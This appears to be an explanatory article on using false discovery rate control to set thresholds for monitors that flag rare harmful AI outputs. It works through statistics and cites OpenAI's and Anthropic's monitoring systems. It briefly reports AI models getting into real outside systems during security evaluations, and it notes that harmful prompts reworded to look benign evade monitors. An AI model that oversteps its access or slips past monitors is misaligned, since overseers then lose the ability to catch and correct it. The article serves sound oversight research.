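# False discovery rate control for flagging rare harmful AI outputs when the benign score distribution is unknown

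## Flagging rare harmful outputs in a very large stream

False discovery rate control is a group of statistical methods for picking a few unusual cases out of a very large number while limiting the share of picks that are wrong. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg gave the idea its standard form in a 1995 paper, and it spread through genetics, where one experiment can test thousands of genes when only a handful matter. Companies that run large AI models have a similar problem. Their models produce millions of replies, nearly all of them harmless, and someone has to decide which ones to examine more closely.

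A monitor first scores each item, which may be a single reply, a conversation, or an agent's whole run. The monitor may be a small classifier or a second language model prompted to look for harmful outputs, and a higher score means the item is more suspicious. The developer picks a threshold, the monitor flags every item that scores at or above it, and people or stronger models review the flagged items. If the threshold is too low, reviewers get too many harmless items, and if it is too high, they never see some of the harmful ones.

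In March 2026 OpenAI described a system of this kind for the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave suspicious ones a category and a severity level, and alerted staff. Over five months it covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which is at most about one for every 10,000 runs, and many of those came from tests in which OpenAI staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), followed by several stages of automated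 review and then a human response.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's models got into real outside systems during security evaluations. To look for more, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but nothing else as severe. Because the first pass searched for internet access rather than harm, it would be unfair to count the other transcripts it selected as errors. But it selected about 2.3 million transcripts for each incident, which is workable only if the second review is also automated.

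### A running example

Suppose a monitor scores 10 million items, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the base rate is one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but the scale is in line with OpenAI's. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and the same standard deviation. The value of μ measures how well the monitor separates the two groups. At μ = 0 the monitor cannot tell them apart, and at μ = 4 a random harmful item outscores a random benign one about 99.8% of the time.

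Assuming that benign scores follow a bell curve loses very little generality, because any continuous distribution can be transformed into a bell curve without changing the order of the items. However, the transformation requires knowing the original distribution, which turns out to be a major limitation. The assumption about harmful scores is a real simplification, since actual harms come in many kinds and some hardly affect the score.

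Developers and researchers often set a monitor's threshold by its false-positive rate, the share of benign items it flags, and 1% is a common choice. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after replying. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These are good results for a check that takes very little compute.

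In the running example, a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to a threshold of 2.33. With 9,999,000 benign items, the monitor raises about 99,990 false alarms. It can raise at most 1,000 true alarms, and with μ = 4 it raises about 953, so about 99% of flags are wrong. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of work for one person.

The general formula appears in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict an agent's misconduct. Write π for the base rate and recall for the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then

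precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

A monitor with 95.3% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has 99% precision on a test set that is half harmful. The same monitor's precision drops to 91% if a tenth of the items are harmful, to 49% if one in 100 is, and to 0.9% if one in 10,000 is. This is why *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the figure from its balanced test sets. Even the lowest of these rates is 100 times the one-in-10,000 rate.

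The same thing happened at MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools and uses language models as judges to look for failures in its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false positives came to dominate the analysts' queue. A second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from six months of evaluations and did not corroborate 94% of them. That doesn't prove the flags were wrong, but the team also checked flags on a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases and confirmed only 24 of 4,002. It then changed the judge models, narrowed the definitions of failure, and in many cases required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. Afterwards 43 of 88 flags were correct. The improvement is large, though the team tuned its settings on the same benchmark and audited the two sets of flags by somewhat different methods. About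 half the flags were still wrong. That proportion was a result of the tuning, whereas false discovery rate control lets the developer choose it beforehand.

### P-values and the two-group model

A raw score of 4 means little by itself, because another monitor might give the same item 0.97 or "moderate", so statisticians convert scores into p-values. An item's p-value is the probability that a benign item would score at least as high. In the running example, a score of 4 has a p-value of about 0.00003. The p-values of benign items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so flagging every item with a p-value of 0.01 or less gives a 1% false-positive rate.

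The figure 0.00003 is the chance that a benign item scores 4 or more, not the chance that an item with such a score is benign. Among 9,999,000 benign items, about 317 will score 4 or more by luck. If μ = 4, so will half of the harmful items, or 500. About 39% of the items that score 4 or more are therefore benign.

That calculation relies on the two-group model, the assumption that each score comes from either the benign or the harmful distribution, with the base rate as the mixing share. Bradley Efron, in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), calls it "too simple to have a single identifiable author". If f₀ is the density of benign scores and f₁ the density of harmful ones, the scores as a whole have the density

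f(s) = (1 − π) f₀(s) + π f₁(s).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an item is benign when all one knows is that it scored at least t:

(1 − π) P₀(t) / [(1 − π) P₀(t) + π P₁(t)],

where P₀(t) and P₁(t) are the probabilities that a benign and a harmful item score t or more. P₀(t) is the false-positive rate at that threshold and P₁(t) is the recall, so the expression is just one minus the precision. A developer who knew π, f₀ and f₁ could work out the right threshold on paper. In practice the base rate and the harmful distribution are almost never known, and the benign one is often in doubt as well.

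### Which errors to count

Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* sorts the results of any flagging rule into a two-by-two table. The table below shows average counts for the running example, with μ = 4 and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,899,010 | V = 99,990 | 9,999,000 |
| Harmful | 47 | S = 953 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,899,057 | R = 100,943 | 10,000,000 |

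The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of items flagged in a single run that are false alarms. Here it is 99%. If the monitor flags nothing, the FDP counts as zero. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, or its average over many runs. *A comparison of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with some Bayesian rules* (2008) credits Benjamini and Hochberg with this formal definition and traces the proportion to an earlier paper by Sorić. Recall is S divided by the number of harmful items, and statisticians call its expected value power.

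The false-positive rate is V divided by the number of benign items (the total of the table's top row), while the FDP is V divided by the number of flags (the total of the middle column). When benign items outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, the false-positive rate can be tiny while the FDP is close to 100%. The terminology makes them easy to confuse. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses "false alarm rate" for the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags, which is the false-positive rate.

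The family-wise error rate, an older and stricter standard, is the chance of raising even one false alarm. It is suitable when a single false alarm would be very serious. It is usually too strict for a review queue, as moving the threshold in the running example while keeping μ at 4 shows.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful items flagged | False alarms as a share of flags | Chance of any false alarm |
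|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 99,990 | 953 | 99% | practically certain |
| 4.50 | 0.00034% | 34 | 309 | 10% | practically certain |
| 5.61 | 0.000001% | 0.1 | 53 | 0.2% | about 10% |

A developer who insists on a 90% chance of no false alarms catches 53 of the 1,000 harmful items, but could catch 309 by accepting 34 false alarms. Most developers would presumably prefer the second option, which is the kind of tradeoff FDR control aims for.

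The FDR is the average FDP, so it does not bound the FDP on any particular occasion. A monitor that flags nothing in nine weeks out of ten and only harmless items in the tenth has an FDR of 10%, even though every flag it raises is false. With hundreds of flags from independent items, the FDP stays fairly close to its average, but with three or four flags it can be far from it.

The rule that the FDP counts as zero when nothing is flagged also matters, most of all when there are no harmful outputs to find. Every flag is then a false alarm, so the FDP is 1 if the monitor flags anything and 0 if it doesn't, and the FDR equals the chance of flagging anything. A limit of 10% therefore means that the monitor flags nothing at least nine times in ten. *False Discovery Rate Control* points out that strict control would be impossible if we averaged only over the occasions with at least one flag, because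 with no harmful items that average is 100% for any rule that ever flags anything.

Controlling the FDR does not limit how much harm the monitor misses. In the middle row of the table, the FDR is about 10%, but 691 of the 1,000 harmful items go unflagged. A monitor that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. Missed harm is also much harder to measure than false flags, because reviewers see only what the monitor sends them. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but that OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Anthropic missed an incident because its first search left out some transcripts. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic found the fourth, which was in the omitted set, only in August, seven months after it happened. Checking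 the flags from the first search would not have revealed it, even if every flag had been correct.

### Two questions

Calculating the threshold of 4.50 required knowing everything about the example, including the base rate and μ. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs neither. It sets the threshold using only the sorted p-values and the developer's chosen FDR target. But with one harmful item in 10,000, the procedure may hardly ever flag anything, and then keeping false alarms down is of little use. Can it find rare harms at this scale, and if so, how far apart must the benign and harmful scores be?

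The p-values are also only as accurate as the benign distribution used to compute them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from one public collection of chats. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from a second collection. In the running example, an error of that size would increase the number of false alarms from 100,000 to 200,000 or more.

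Small errors in the assumed benign distribution matter more further out in the tail. Suppose the benign scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 when the developer believes it is 1. At the threshold of 2.33, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.7%. At 4.50, the number of false alarms rises from 34 to about 215, and their share of the flags from 10% to 41%. In his chapter, Efron discusses several limitations of the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee and considers most of them not too important in practice, except for the choice of the benign distribution. How much of the guarantee remains when the developer has to estimate that distribution, either from the traffic itself or from a separate sample of supposedly harmless interactions?

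## How the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets the flagging threshold

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) takes the p-values of all m items and a target level α, and returns a threshold. According to Neuvial (2010), in *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures*, Seeger reported in 1968 that Eklund had used the rule in the early 1960s for a different testing problem. Simes mentioned it in 1986 as an exploratory tool, and Hommel showed in 1988 that it does not control the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proved that it controls the false discovery rate, at least when the tests are independent.

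### The rule, worked by hand

The procedure has four steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the limit αk/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag the k items with the smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its limit, flag nothing.

Here is the calculation for ten invented p-values with α = 0.1, which makes the limits 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10.

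| k | p-value | Limit (0.01 × k) | Within limit? | Estimated false share (10 × p-value / k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes | 2% |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | 4% |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | 11% |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | yes | 9% |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | yes | 9.6% |
| 6 | 0.071 | 0.06 | no | 12% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.07 | no | 41% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.08 | no | 58% |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.09 | no | 76% |
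| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | no | 93% |

The largest k that passes is 5, so BH flags the first five items. That includes the third item, even though 0.034 is above its own limit of 0.03.

The last column shows why. Suppose the developer flags every item with a p-value of t or less. Benign p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if nearly all of the m items are benign, about mt of them will be flagged by chance. Dividing mt by the number of items actually flagged gives an estimate of the false share. With a threshold of 0.034, the developer expects 0.34 false alarms among three flags, or 11%. Raising the threshold to 0.048 increases the expected false alarms to 0.48 but produces five flags, so the estimate falls to 9.6%. BH picks the longest list whose estimated false share is no more than α. Benjamini and Hochberg prove this as a second theorem about their procedure.

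The same rule can be shown on a graph with a curve and a straight line. The curve is the empirical distribution of the p-values, which gives, for each t between 0 and 1, the share of all p-values that are t or less. The line is t/α, which has slope 10 when α = 0.1. The BH threshold is the largest t at which the curve is on or above the line. In the example, this is t = 0.05, where both are at 0.5. At t = 0.071, the curve is at 0.6 and the line is at 0.71.

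If all the items were benign, the curve would follow the diagonal closely, and the much steeper line would be above it almost everywhere. Harmful items produce a surplus of very small p-values, which can lift the left end of the curve above the line. BH flags items only if the curve rises above the line, which occasionally happens by chance even when no items are harmful.

### Between no correction and Bonferroni

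*On False Discovery Rate Thresholding for Classification Under Sparsity* (Neuvial and Roquain, 2012) points out that the BH threshold always lies between two simpler ones. The looser one is α itself, with no correction for the number of items, which flags 10% of benign items when α = 0.1. The stricter one is α/m, the Bonferroni threshold. If each of m items has at most an α/m chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most α, so Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate.

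BH uses the threshold αk/m, which equals the Bonferroni threshold when BH flags one item and increases in proportion to the number of flags. On the ten p-values above, the uncorrected threshold flags six items, BH five and Bonferroni two. Benjamini and Hochberg's example comes from a trial of two heart attack treatments in 421 patients, with 15 comparisons of outcomes after treatment. At a level of 0.05, nine comparisons pass with no correction, four with BH and three with Bonferroni. The comparison that passes with BH but not with Bonferroni is the one showing fewer deaths, which was among the trial's main conclusions.

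The gap between BH and Bonferroni can be much larger when there are more items. In *False Discovery Rate Control*, BH at α = 0.1 finds 28 genes among 6,033 from a prostate cancer study, while a refined version of Bonferroni finds nine. A longer list is better only if the extra items are real effects, so Benjamini and Hochberg checked this with simulations in which they knew the right answers. In one setting with 32 real effects of varying size, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and BH detected 65%. Monitoring would favour BH less, because at least a quarter of the hypotheses in these simulations had real effects, while a monitor might see one harmful item in 10,000. The limit αk/m loosens only if there are enough clear detections to raise k.

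### Why the false discovery rate stays below the target

BH chooses the threshold using the estimate mt/R, where R is the number of flags. For independent p-values, choosing the most favourable threshold after seeing the data doesn't make the true error rate higher than the estimate. The original proof used induction, but Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short, simpler proof that works by changing a single p-value to zero. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) credits that argument to a 2001 paper by Benjamini and Yekutieli.

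Let m₀ be the number of benign items. Each benign item adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion if BH flags it and nothing otherwise. The FDR is therefore the sum of the m₀ expected contributions, and the proof shows that each equals α/m.

If we set the p-value p of one benign item to zero, leave all the other p-values alone, and run BH again, we get a new number of flags, R′. R′ is at least 1 because zero is below every limit.

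If BH flagged the item in the first run, the second run produces the same list, so R′ = R. The item's p-value was already at or below the limit αR/m, and therefore below every larger limit. Lowering it to zero does not change how many p-values lie within any of those limits, so the list cannot get longer. Conversely, if p ≤ αR′/m, BH must have flagged the item in the first run, so the item is on the original list exactly when p ≤ αR′/m.

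The table gives an example of each case. BH flagged the item with p-value 0.034. Setting that p-value to zero still gives five flags and a limit of 0.05, which is above 0.034. BH did not flag the item with p-value 0.071. Setting that p-value to zero gives six flags and a limit of 0.06, which is below 0.071.

The item's contribution is therefore 1/R′ if p ≤ αR′/m, and zero otherwise. R′ depends only on the other items, so if the p-values are independent, knowing R′ gives no information about p. Since p is uniform, the probability that it is at most αR′/m is just αR′/m. The expected contribution is

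(αR′/m) × (1/R′) = α/m.

R′ cancels out. A longer list makes it easier for a benign item to get onto it, but each false alarm then counts for less, by the same factor. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ benign items gives

FDR = α × m₀/m.

So the false discovery rate equals the target level times the benign share. A simulation in *False Discovery Rate Control* matches this well. In 1,000 batches of 3,000 independent scores, with 95% of the items null and α = 0.1, the false discovery proportion averaged 0.095 but varied a good deal between batches, with a standard deviation of 0.038.

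### What the proof needs

One of the proof's two assumptions about benign items is that their p-values are uniform. The proof also holds under the slightly weaker condition that the chance of a benign p-value of t or less is at most t. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls any p-value with this property valid. If benign p-values tend to be larger than uniform ones, the FDR is below α × m₀/m and the monitor misses some items it could have flagged.

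Errors in the other direction are much worse. If benign items get p-values below the relevant threshold c times as often as they should, the FDR is roughly c times the target. In the running example with μ = 5, the earlier mistake of assuming a standard deviation of 1 when it is actually 1.1 makes BH with a 10% target flag about 800 harmful items and 770 benign ones, so 49% of the flags are false. The developer could not detect this from the output, because the procedure's estimate of the false share is still 10%.

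The other assumption is that each benign p-value is independent of all the others, which is doubtful when many items come from the same user or the same agent's run.

The proof allows the p-values of harmful items to follow any distribution, and Benjamini and Hochberg note that they do not have to be independent of one another. If one attacker sends 500 nearly identical requests, the harmful scores will be correlated, but the guarantee still holds as long as the benign scores are unaffected. The developer also does not need to know how well the monitor separates harmful items from benign ones.

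### The running example

Now keep μ = 5 but give the developer the correct benign distribution. With 10 million items, the empirical distribution of the p-values stays close to its expected shape, so it is possible to calculate where the BH threshold will fall. At a threshold score s, the developer expects 10,000,000 × P₀(s) false alarms if all items are benign. BH lowers s until this number reaches one tenth of the flags:

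10,000,000 × P₀(s) = 0.1 × [9,999,000 × P₀(s) + 1,000 × P₁(s)].

The solution is s = 4.303, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0000084. BH flags about 841 items, of which 757 are harmful and 84 are benign. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 70 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for the 1% false-positive rate. In any one run, the benign share of flagged items will usually be within two percentage points of 10%.

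| Rule | Threshold score | Harmful items flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected (p ≤ 0.1) | 1.28 | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| BH at α = 0.1 | 4.30 | 757 | 84 |
| Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.1/m) | 5.61 | 270 | 0.1 |

BH finds nearly three times as many harmful items as Bonferroni, with 84 false alarms. The result depends heavily on the monitor, and recall drops quickly as μ decreases.

### Why the base rate can stay unknown

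The BH calculation uses the p-values, m and α. It doesn't need the base rate, because the limit αk/m adjusts to the number of harmful items in the data. More harmful items produce more very small p-values, which increases k and loosens the limit, while fewer harmful items tighten it. Neuvial and Roquain call this adaptation to unknown sparsity. The next table shows this for 10 million items with μ = 5 and α = 0.1.

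| Base rate | BH threshold score | Harmful items flagged | False alarms | False share with a fixed threshold of 4.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.72 | 9,000 of 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.30 | 757 of 1,000 | 84 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.85 | 56 of 100 | 6 | 53% |

BH keeps the share of flags that are false at about 10% in all three rows. If a developer instead kept the threshold that is right when one item in 10,000 is harmful, more than half of the flags would be false once harmful items became ten times rarer. If harmful items became ten times more common, the fixed threshold would raise very few false alarms but would miss about 1,400 harmful items that BH would catch.

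Because the FDR is α × m₀/m, BH is stricter than necessary when some items are harmful. If only half the items were benign, BH at α = 0.1 would have an FDR of 5%, and the developer could run it at 0.2 without exceeding the original target. Several methods therefore estimate the benign share and run BH at α divided by that estimate. Neuvial describes one by Storey, which counts the p-values above some point such as 0.5. Few harmful items should have p-values that large, so doubling the count above 0.5 estimates the number of benign items.

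Adjusting α for the estimated benign share adds practically nothing for a monitor looking for rare harms. The benign share in the running example is 0.9999, so even a developer who knew it exactly would raise α only from 0.1 to 0.10001, which adds about a fiftieth of one flag on average. The estimate is also too noisy to help. With 10 million independent p-values, Storey's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, three times the harmful share of 0.0001. Neuvial's results on methods that estimate the benign share exclude the case where the harmful share shrinks toward zero as the number of items grows. It is simpler to assume that all items are benign when estimating false alarms, as the original procedure does.

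### The last item on the list

The 10% applies to the list as a whole, and some flags are much more reliable than others. The local false discovery rate is the probability that an item with exactly a given score is benign, whereas the FDR describes all the items at or above a threshold. In the two-group model it is

local rate at score s = (1 − π) f₀(s) / f(s).

*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* shows that the false discovery rate beyond a threshold is the average of the local false discovery rates beyond it. If the local rate falls as scores rise, an output right at the threshold is more likely to be a false positive than the average flagged output.

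In the running example, the density of harmful scores divided by the density of benign scores is exp(μs − μ²/2), which is about 8,240 at s = 4.303 and μ = 5. But there are 9,999 benign items for every harmful one, so the odds that an item with this score is harmful are 8,240 to 9,999. The last item that BH flags therefore has about a 55% probability of being benign, even though 90% of the flagged list is harmful.

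Most of the false alarms score near the threshold. About 503 of the 841 flagged items score 5 or more, and only three of those are benign. Of the other 338, 81 (24%) are benign. A team that can review only part of the list should start with the highest scores.

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, found the same problem when they repeated Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations with a 5% target. In some settings, the last discovery was false more than 30% of the time. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, warn against misreading q-values. Software often reports a q-value for each item, which is the smallest target level at which the procedure would flag it. An item with a q-value of 0.1 belongs to a list that is about 10% false, but the q-value is easily misread as a 10% chance that the item itself is benign. In their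 simulation, people who read q-values that way would be consistently overconfident. In the running example, they would understate the last item's chance of being benign by a factor of more than five.

Soloff and colleagues propose a rule that limits the chance that the last flagged item is a false flag. It flags the k smallest p-values, where k minimises the k-th smallest p-value minus ℓk/m and ℓ is the chosen limit. On the ten p-values, setting ℓ to 0.1 flags only two items, and setting it to 0.2 flags the same five as BH. In the running example, ℓ = 0.2 puts the threshold at about 4.62. The monitor then flags about 648 harmful items and 19 benign ones, which is 109 fewer correct flags and 65 fewer false ones than with BH. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a wasted review. A developer could get the same threshold by running BH with a target of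 about 3%, but would have to know the base rate and μ to calculate that target.

The local rate uses only the score, so a reviewer who knows more about an item may reasonably reach a different probability. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* gives the example of a gene with a 40% local rate in a study where 90% of genes are null. If earlier research gave this gene an even chance of being null, the probability that it is null given its score drops to 6.9%. An account's history of serious violations would change the calculation for a monitor's flag in much the same way.

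### When nothing harmful is present

If no items are harmful, every flag is false, so the FDR is the probability of flagging anything. Since m₀ = m in this case, the formula gives a probability of exactly α. Wang notes that Simes had already proved this case, as a test of whether a set of hypotheses contains any real effect.

A developer who runs BH once a day on harmless traffic with a 10% target would therefore get false alarms on about three days a month. With millions of independent items, about four out of five of these days bring only a single flag. Every flag on harmless traffic is false, whatever the target level, so a reviewer who receives one flag after a long quiet period cannot assume that it has a 90% chance of being right. That chance depends on how often harmful items occur, which BH does not estimate.

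## How well a monitor must separate harmful from benign outputs

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) guarantee holds for any monitor, even one whose scores have the same distribution for harmful and benign items (μ = 0). With such a monitor, BH behaves as it does on harmless traffic, keeping the false discovery rate at the 10% target but finding practically no harm. How much harm BH finds depends on how far apart the two groups of scores are.

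### Recall in the running example

The table shows what BH finds with monitors of different quality, still with 10 million items, 1,000 of them harmful, and α = 0.1. The second column gives AUROC, the most common headline measure for monitors. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a random harmful item outscores a random benign one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

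| μ | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Harmful items BH flags | BH false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 309 | 34 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.6% | 757 | 84 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 99.99% | 960 | 107 |

With μ = 2, BH flags nothing in about three out of four runs. Between μ = 3 and μ = 5, the AUROC rises by less than 0.02, while recall under BH rises from 2% to 76%.

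The reason is how few false alarms the developer can afford, and that part of the arithmetic doesn't depend on bell curves. If at most a share α of the flags may be false, the false-positive rate can be at most about

recall × π/(1 − π) × α/(1 − α).

In the running example, the false positive rate can be at most recall × 0.000011. A monitor that catches every harmful item can flag at most one benign item in 90,000, and a monitor that catches half of the harmful items can flag at most one in 180,000.

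### Why a high AUROC is not enough

False-positive rates below one in 90,000 cover about a thousandth of one percent of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a monitor's performance in that range can change the area under the curve by at most about 0.00001.

A hypothetical monitor that gives every harmful item a p-value of 0.00002 has an AUROC of 0.99998, higher than the monitor with μ = 5. But any threshold that catches the 1,000 harmful items also flags about 200 benign ones, so 17% of the flags are false. BH with a 10% target therefore flags nothing in about nine runs out of ten, whereas it flags 757 harmful items with the μ = 5 monitor.

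### The boundary for finding harmful items

For bell-curve scores, a short calculation gives the separation that a monitor needs. Write the base rate as m to the power −β, with β between 0 and 1, so that a larger β means rarer harm. In the running example β is 4/7, or about 0.57. The share of benign items that score above a high threshold t is roughly exp(−t²/2), leaving out factors that matter less as t grows, so the threshold lets through about m × exp(−t²/2) false alarms. There are m^(1−β) harmful items. For the false alarms to be fewer than that, t must exceed

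√(2β log m),

where log is the natural logarithm. But the monitor catches at least half of the harmful items only if t is no higher than μ. Both conditions can hold only if μ itself exceeds √(2β log m), which is 4.29 in the running example.

Since m^(−β) is the base rate π, the boundary equals √(2 log(1/π)), which doesn't depend on the number of items. Scoring ten times as much traffic with the same base rate therefore doesn't make it easier to find most of the harmful items. The boundary is 3.72 when one item in 1,000 is harmful and 5.26 when one in a million is.

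A developer with a weaker monitor can still keep the share of false positives fairly low by setting the threshold well above μ, but will then miss nearly all harmful items. With μ = 3, BH puts the threshold at about 5.04, and only 2% of harmful items score that high.

Arias-Castro and Chen (2017), in *Distribution-free multiple testing*, turn this rough argument into a theorem. They judge a procedure by adding its false discovery rate to the expected share of harmful items it misses. Flagging nothing gives a total of 1, so a procedure with a total near 1 is hardly better than flagging nothing. They assume independent scores and write the shift as μ = √(2r log m). If r is below β, no threshold rule can keep its total below 1 as m grows, even if the threshold is chosen with knowledge of which items are harmful. If r is above β, the total for BH goes to zero, provided its target level also falls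 slowly to zero. BH therefore succeeds wherever any threshold rule can, without requiring knowledge of β or r.

The theorem describes a limit, and with 10 million items performance changes gradually around the boundary. At μ = 4.29, BH with a 10% target finds 45% of the harmful items. At μ = 4, below the boundary, the total is 0.79, so BH is still somewhat useful. Finding 90% of the harmful items requires a μ of about 5.55.

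Arias-Castro and Chen also cover benign distributions with heavier tails than the bell curve. For the double-exponential distribution, whose tail falls off like exp(−x), the shift must exceed β log m. In the running example that is 9.2, or about 6.5 standard deviations, compared with 4.29 for the bell curve. A monitor that occasionally gives harmless items extreme scores therefore needs much more separation on average. Arias-Castro and Chen prove the same optimality for a procedure by Barber and Candès that doesn't require knowing the benign distribution but requires it to be symmetric around zero. There is little reason to expect a monitor's benign scores to have this symmetry.

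### Detecting that harm is present

Detecting that the traffic contains some harmful items takes much less separation than identifying them. Suppose μ = 3 and the developer counts the items that score 4 or more. About 317 benign items would score that high, with a standard deviation of 18. The harmful items add about 159, almost nine standard deviations, so the developer can be practically certain that something harmful is there. But only a third of the 476 items are harmful, and BH would flag only about 23 items.

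The general boundary comes from comparing the surplus with the random variation in the benign count. At a threshold of 2μ, harmful items add roughly m^(1−β) × exp(−μ²/2) to the count, while the benign count varies by roughly √m × exp(−μ²). The surplus stands out if μ²/2 exceeds (β − 1/2) log m, which means r exceeds β − 1/2. Arias-Castro and Chen trace this boundary to work by Ingster and note that below it, no test does better than guessing when m is large. The boundary applies for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and a different formula applies when harm is rarer. In the running example, detecting the surplus requires μ above 1.52, compared with 4.29 for finding the harmful items. This limit is also optimistic at this scale, since even with μ = 2, a simple count gives a surplus of at most 1.4 standard deviations at any threshold.

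A developer whose monitor falls between the two boundaries could use the surplus to decide whether to investigate further or to build a better monitor. But if the benign scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, as in the earlier examples, nearly 1,400 benign items would score 4 or more, and the developer would see a large surplus even if no items were harmful.

### Whether another rule could do better

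Arias-Castro and Chen compare BH only with other threshold rules, and their limit concerns whether the errors vanish. In *Large-scale Multiple Testing*, Nie and Wu (2024) look for the best trade-off between false discoveries and misses that any rule can achieve. They use the two-group model with a fixed base rate as the number of items grows, and they measure misses as the share of unflagged items that are harmful.

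Each fixed threshold gives a pair of error rates, and these pairs form a curve. Nie and Wu prove that the best possible trade-off is the highest convex curve that never rises above this one. Where the original curve lies above the convex one, picking at random between two thresholds does better than any single threshold. It also does better than BH there, because BH's threshold approaches a fixed value as the number of items grows. In one of their examples, a quarter of the items are real effects, μ is 0.5 and the limit on the FDR is 30%. The best rule flags everything with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The best deterministic rule on 5,000 items also flags either all of them or none. Nie and Wu show that for every μ, however large, randomly flagging everything or nothing does better than the fixed threshold if the FDR limit is low enough.

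The running example with μ = 3 has the same problem. A developer could ignore the scores and flag all 10 million items with probability 10% and none otherwise. The FDR is just under 10%, and the average recall is 10%, five times what BH achieves. No one would want this rule, because it sends reviewers 10 million items one time in ten and finds nothing the rest of the time. It looks good only because the FDR is an average over runs. Nie and Wu's second theorem covers rules that keep the false discovery proportion within the limit with a probability that approaches 1. Among these rules, a single threshold is optimal, and so is BH once it is adjusted for the benign share, though the adjustment makes practically no difference for rare harms. A team with a fixed number of reviewers would probably prefer this stricter requirement, so the result is a criticism of the FDR as a goal more than of BH.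 Better monitoring also has to come from better scores, because a more sophisticated threshold will add little.

### What real monitors achieve

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested monitors that read a model's internal activity on 15 language models. On 600 held-out prompts similar to the training data, the monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998, about the same as μ = 4. They then used 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look benign, for example by wrapping the request in a legitimate-sounding argument, and 536 benign prompts reworded to look harmful. For each model, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. The models' own refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard, one of the monitors, caught 23% when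 it read the end of the user's instruction and 44% when it read the last position before the reply. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught about 40%. The 44% figure came from a signal that closely followed the model's own decision to refuse, so that version of Latent Guard is less useful for catching requests that the model is willing to answer.

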